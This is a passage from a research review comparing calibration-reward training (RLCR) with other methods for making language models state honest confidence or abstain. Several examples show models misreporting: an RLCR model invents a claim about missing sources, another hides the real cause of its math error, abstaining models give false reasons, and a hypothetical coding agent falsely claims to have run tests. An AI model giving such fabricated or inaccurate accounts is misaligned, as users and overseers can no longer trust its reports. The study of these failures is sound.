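Wang, Luo and colleagues got the opposite result on the 2024 AIME, where RLCR scored 59.5% and RLVR 52.9%, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. The two methods scored about the same on the 2025 and 2026 exams. Both groups trained Qwen3-8B on the same problems, so the details of training must matter a great deal. Ma and colleagues limited responses to 3,000 tokens, which is short for AIME problems, while Wang, Luo and colleagues allowed 8,192 and discarded questions during training if the model's answers were all right or all wrong. This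 filtering would have removed many of the questions on which RLCR mainly teaches a model to lower its confidence. Neither group tested which difference was responsible.

### The gradient-conflict argument

Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between gradients, the directions in which training moves a model's parameters. They consider all the responses a model might give to one question, where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and φ is the confidence attached to the response. They assume that the model is overconfident, so its average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and that its confident responses are correct more often than its hesitant ones.

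An overconfident model can improve its calibration by making high-confidence responses less likely. But these are also the responses most likely to be correct, so the same change lowers accuracy. In the paper's notation, ℓ is the calibration loss and c is the average confidence. The inner product of the accuracy gradient and the calibration gradient, which is negative when they point in conflicting directions, is

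−(∂ℓ/∂c) · Cov(R, φ)

The derivative is positive because the model is overconfident, and the covariance is positive because confidence is informative, so the whole expression is negative.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because two objectives can have the same optimum and still favor different steps on the way there.

The argument doesn't fit RLCR very well, though. The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence to match, but accuracy changes as the model learns. The proof also concerns average confidence, whereas RLCR scores each response separately. At a stated confidence of q, RLCR rewards a correct answer by 2q more than a wrong one. At 90% confidence this difference is 1.8, compared with 1 under RLVR, so the Brier term strengthens an overconfident model's incentive to be right. It weakens that incentive only when confidence is below 50%.

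This suggests another possible reason for losses on hard problems, although no experiment here tests it. With honest confidence, the expected reward is p², where p is the chance of success. Raising p from 5% to 15% therefore adds only 0.02, compared with 0.10 under RLVR. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation would magnify such small differences, so this explanation is weaker for any experiment that kept the division.

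### Training the answer and the confidence separately

Ma and colleagues' own method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness. It penalizes the confidence tokens by the distance between the stated confidence and a target halfway between the group's success rate and the outcome of that response. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 0.875 for the correct ones and 0.375 for the wrong ones.

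Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% on the five mathematics tests, with an ECE of 0.13. It matched RLVR's accuracy without the confidence prompt and was slightly better calibrated than RLCR. The MIT developers had less success when they restricted the calibration reward to the analysis and confidence tokens, but they applied it to a finished RLVR model, while DCPO trains accuracy and calibration together.

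DCPO's reward is theoretically flawed because the distance from a target is not a proper scoring rule. The average distance is smallest at the median of the possible targets, not at their mean. In the example above, a model that couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would earn the most reward by stating a confidence of 0.875 every time, although only 75% of its answers were correct.

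DCPO's advantage also did not appear in experiments by Wang, Luo and colleagues. On mathematics, they measured an accuracy of 64.7% for DCPO and 65.3% for RLCR. DCPO had a slightly lower ECE, but its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.82 for RLCR.

### A probe as a rival

The least favorable results for RLCR come from Wang, Zuo and colleagues. RLCR's ECE on mathematics was 0.19, higher than RLVR's 0.13, and changing the weight of the Brier term traded accuracy against calibration without consistently improving both. However, RLCR's ECE was based on the confidence the model wrote, while RLVR's was based on the output of a small neural network that the researchers had trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. The results therefore don't show that RLVR's stated confidence would have been better calibrated than RLCR's.

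These experiments show that a probe, which takes little compute, can be a serious alternative to RLCR. The researchers trained the probe on roughly 10,000 examples from 80 mathematics problems, and it also worked well on unfamiliar material. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, RLVR with the probe had an accuracy of 47.6% and an ECE of 0.11. RLCR had an accuracy of 37.6% and an ECE of 0.56, which means that its average confidence was about 94%. In the MIT experiments, by contrast, the probe transferred poorly and RLCR's ECE on GPQA was between 0.10 and 0.16. The starting model may explain part of this difference, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

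### The confidence values a model already uses

GRPO learns only from the confidence values a model already produces, and Wang, Luo and colleagues found that these values span a narrow range before training. They sampled ten responses per question from each of three open models, and fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 0.5.

They then worked out how this slows learning. If the model states a value with probability π, the gradient that makes that value more or less likely is π(u − J), where u is the expected calibration reward for stating it and J is the average over all values. A value that the model states 1% of the time therefore receives at most a hundredth of the largest possible adjustment, even if it is the right one.

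After RLCR training, the three most common confidence values on a typical mathematics test still accounted for about two thirds of responses. Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath, a harder test, than on MATH-500, but average confidence was only about 10 points lower. The model still learned to rank its answers despite this narrow range, with an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.73 for RLVR.

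To widen the range of stated confidences, the researchers added a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. In the model's own responses, they replaced each stated confidence with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome, much as DCPO does. They then selected equal numbers of responses for each target value, so that low confidences were as common as high ones. Adding this stage lowered RLCR's ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other tasks, and raised average accuracy by almost two points on both. Because the RLCR reward was the same with and without the stage, much of RLCR's remaining calibration error seems to come from the confidence values that the model used before reinforcement learning. However, the researchers had to sample more than 1.8 million responses to build the stage's training set.

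## Whether calibrated confidence is honest reporting

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Honesty here means that its stated confidence matches its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. A weather forecaster who firmly believes a false theory can honestly report 90% confidence and be wrong most of the time. Another forecaster, who can tell which days will be wet, could report the yearly average chance of rain every morning and be perfectly calibrated while withholding what they know about each day.

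Researchers cannot directly observe how confident a language model is in its answer, so they look for signs of this in the model's internal probabilities or in its other responses to the same question. They then compare these signs with the model's stated confidence.

### Calibration without disclosure

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. It can tell the two kinds apart, but it always states a confidence of 0.6. Its accuracy is 60%, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is 0.24, while stating 0.9 and 0.3 would give 0.15. The average RLCR reward is accuracy minus the Brier score, which is 0.36 for the constant report and 0.45 for the informative one. Moving from 0.6 to the true chance raises the average reward by 0.09 on each kind of question.

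RLCR therefore rewards a model for reporting the distinctions it can make, which a reward based on ECE alone would not do. But if the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart, 0.6 is its best report and an honest one. A model that could tell them apart but still reported 0.6 for both would give the same answers and confidences.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports the average probability that the RLVR model gave to the tokens of its final answer, which helps to distinguish not knowing which answers are doubtful from not disclosing it. On HotpotQA, this probability had an AUROC of 0.72, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. The model therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that its stated confidence, nearly constant at 100%, did not convey. The RLCR model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69.

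This evidence is limited because token probabilities depend on wording as well as belief. They also tend to be high, since the model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning. In the mathematics experiment, their AUROC was only 0.52, close to chance, so they gave the RLVR model little information to report about whether its answers were correct.

### How stable the number is

If a stated confidence reflects a settled estimate, it should change little when the model analyzes the same answer again. The MIT developers kept the solution and answer fixed and sampled 16 new analyses from the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model, each ending in a confidence. The standard deviation of these confidences was low for most questions. It was higher when the model also generated new reasoning and a new answer, which sometimes differed from the original. This difference is encouraging, because a model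 that gave the same confidence for everything would show no variation in either test.

A model's confidence can also be checked without knowing the correct answers. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidences in rival answers should add up to at most 1. The developers sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer and added up the averages. RLCR's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA. They exceeded 1 on unfamiliar datasets but stayed much closer to it than RLVR's did. A model that gives one answer 0.7 in one response and a rival answer 0.6 in another must be overconfident about at least one of them. On unfamiliar tasks, the stated confidence therefore seems to partly reflect the model's assessment of the argument it has just written, and the model can rate a different argument about as highly.

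### Consistency and truth

Some researchers define honesty in terms of calibration. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) uses "honesty alignment" for a model's ability to recognize the limits of its knowledge and express calibrated confidence. Its formal target is stricter than a low ECE, because confidence must match the model's accuracy on each question, so a model that always stated 0.6 would fail even if 60% of its answers were correct.

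Their training method nevertheless treats self-report and calibration as two stages. First the model learns to predict how often its sampled answers agree with its main answer, which requires no answer key. Then it learns to correct that prediction using questions with known answers. Training on 1,000 such questions gave about 98% of the performance of training on more than 560,000. In their data, agreement between samples correlated strongly with accuracy but was generally higher than accuracy. So a model that accurately reported its own consistency would be honest in a meaningful sense but would still be overconfident.

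Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn when trained to predict their own accuracy. They used supervised learning with a squared-error loss on ten open models, not RLCR. A linear probe made the prediction before the model answered a multiple-choice question, and the model wrote no reasoning. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option, and consistency as how much it concentrated its probability on a single option, right or wrong.

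After training, the models' predicted accuracy had an average correlation of 0.73 with their actual accuracy on held-out topics. But they also predicted high accuracy on many questions where they reliably chose the same wrong option. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and 0.81 with their accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. When the researchers gave the arithmetic-trained models medical and science questions, the predictions again correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy.

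Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns how often it is right on familiar topics, but on other topics can judge only by how firmly it holds its answer. A firmly held false belief then produces the same internal signal as a true one. If the model reports high confidence in such a belief, the report is honest but wrong, and a stronger incentive to report honestly would not correct the error.

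The same limit could explain some of RLCR's overconfidence on unfamiliar tasks, although an RLCR model can also examine its written reasoning before it gives a number. A voting experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards* suggests that the model's confidence reflects more than how consistently it answers. The developers sampled several responses to each question and weighted each response's vote by its confidence. Averaged over seven datasets, six of them out of domain, the weighted vote was more accurate than either a plain majority vote or the single most confident response. If confidence measured only how consistently the model answered a question, every response to that question would have the same weight, and the weighted vote would match the majority vote. If it measured how common each answer was, the weights would only reinforce the majority.

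### The words around the number

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that a calibrated model can still mislead people. In one example, a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration, but it presents every answer as fact. Readers who trust it will be wrong 30% of the time. RLCR avoids the simplest version of this problem by training the model to state its confidence in the response, provided that the software shows that confidence to readers. The objection is stronger for the written analysis, because the RLCR reward doesn't check whether it is true.

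*Beyond Binary Rewards* includes a sample question about who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018; the correct answer is Annick Bricaud. The RLVR model answered Laurence C. Smith, with a confidence of 100 out of 100. The RLCR model answered David W. Schiedek, with a confidence of 0.25, and wrote in its analysis that this was not a well-known name in oceanography. Its reward would be −0.06, compared with −1 if it had given a confidence of 1.

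The confidence number in the RLCR response is reasonably cautious and would give any reader good reason to check the name. But the analysis supports that number with an invented claim that the Society's website and other reliable sources do not provide the winner's name. The response contains no search of any website, and the model's earlier reasoning included only a note that it would need to look the answer up.

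In a mathematics example, the RLCR model was asked how many different films five friends had seen. It answered 71, with a confidence of 0.6, but the correct answer was 63. It had removed duplicates of films that all five watched together but not of those that smaller groups shared. Its analysis did not mention this mistake and attributed the uncertainty to an ambiguous phrase in the question.

These are only two examples, and the smaller classifiers in the developers' broader test did benefit from RLCR's analyses. However, the developers removed only the confidence field from RLCR's responses, and an analysis can also express the confidence in words, as in one HotpotQA sample that ends by calling it "relatively low". A small classifier could learn to recognize such phrases without using any of the specific doubts. The experiment also doesn't show that the model's own confidence number depends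 on its analysis, and RLCR kept most of its calibration when the developers told it to skip the analysis.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

A simpler way to discourage bluffing is to make declining to answer worth more than a mistake. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. They tested Llama 3.1 (8B) on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. After training with these rewards, the model answered 19.4% of questions wrongly and 56.6% correctly. When they treated abstentions as errors during training, it answered 39.5% wrongly and 60.3% correctly. They point out that even a perfectly calibrated model will produce falsehoods if it always answers. The RLCR model produced one when it named Schiedek.

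The abstention baseline in *Beyond Binary Rewards* used TruthRL's rewards on a different scale. The baseline's high expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.31 suggests that learning when to abstain doesn't teach a model to state accurate probabilities. But the developers forbade abstention in that test, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have abstained on the right questions.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) compared the two approaches more directly in *Honesty over Accuracy*. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. As with the evaluation penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B for each penalty. They also trained one RLCR model and discarded answers whose stated confidence was below the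 threshold.

The table shows their results on the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset, as percentages of all responses. The score is the percentage correct minus λ times the percentage wrong.

| Penalty (λ) | Threshold | RLCR, correct | RLCR, wrong | Hesitation, correct | Hesitation, wrong | Hesitation's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.7 | 11.3 | 88.5 | 11.4 | −0.3 |
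| 1 | 0.50 | 87.3 | 7.4 | 87.6 | 6.3 | +1.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 85.8 | 6.1 | +4.4 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 80.9 | 5.8 | 81.8 | 5.2 | +4.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 42.7 | 2.6 | 62.9 | 2.8 | +18.6 |

The two methods should in theory make the same decisions if the RLCR model is calibrated and equally good at the task, but Reinforced Hesitation did better whenever errors were penalized, and much better at the highest penalty. Part of the gap at the highest penalty probably comes from RLCR's coarse confidence values. Raising the threshold from 0.83 to 0.91 discarded 41% of RLCR's responses, although about 92% of these were correct. Many may have had a stated confidence of 0.9, just below the exact threshold of 0.909. Keeping the discarded responses would have raised RLCR's score by about 6 points, still leaving it about 12 points behind.

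Reinforced Hesitation may train models to make better decisions about when to answer, but "I don't know" conveys less than a numerical confidence, and a high penalty can make it misleading. With a penalty of ten, a model that has an 85% chance of being right expects more reward for claiming not to know than for answering. RLCR would reward the same model for stating 0.85. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model without a penalty and another with a penalty of ten. On one logic puzzle, the first found the solution on every attempt, while the second abstained 72% of the time. They also examined the wording of 44 abstentions. The model cited time or effort in 59% of them and described the problem as too hard in only 23%.

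### What the marker accepts

RLCR and the abstention rewards both depend on the program that grades the answers. In the RLCR theorem, the success probability is the chance that this grader accepts an answer, whether or not the answer is true. Suppose the grader rejects a fifth of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. A model with a 90% chance of being right then gets the highest expected reward by stating a confidence of 0.72. If the answer key contains a popular misconception, the model gets the highest expected reward by repeating it with high confidence. A test that used the same grader would show excellent calibration in both cases.

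One HotpotQA question in *Beyond Binary Rewards* asks for the nationality of the actor Jacques Sernas, and the answer key gives "Lithuanian-born French". The RLCR model answered "French", with a confidence of 0.4. Grading on this dataset requires an exact match, so the answer counts as wrong, although many people would accept it. Training on such questions teaches a model to predict the wording of the answer key as well as the facts.

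Mathematics is easier to mark, but Mohamadi and colleagues found that between 10% and 21% of their models' answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation. The MIT developers restricted their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers to reduce such marking errors. A poor marker can also ruin training. When Wei and colleagues trained their model with a simple rule-based marker instead of a language model judging its answers, it learned to decline almost every question. It answered 3.6% of questions wrongly and, judging by its published scores, almost none correctly.

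Even perfectly calibrated confidence would cover only one part of honesty. RLCR trains a model to report its confidence in an answer that a program can check, but it does not score what the model says about its motives or actions. A coding agent could give an accurate probability that its program works while falsely claiming to have run the tests, and it would receive the same RLCR reward as if the claim were true.
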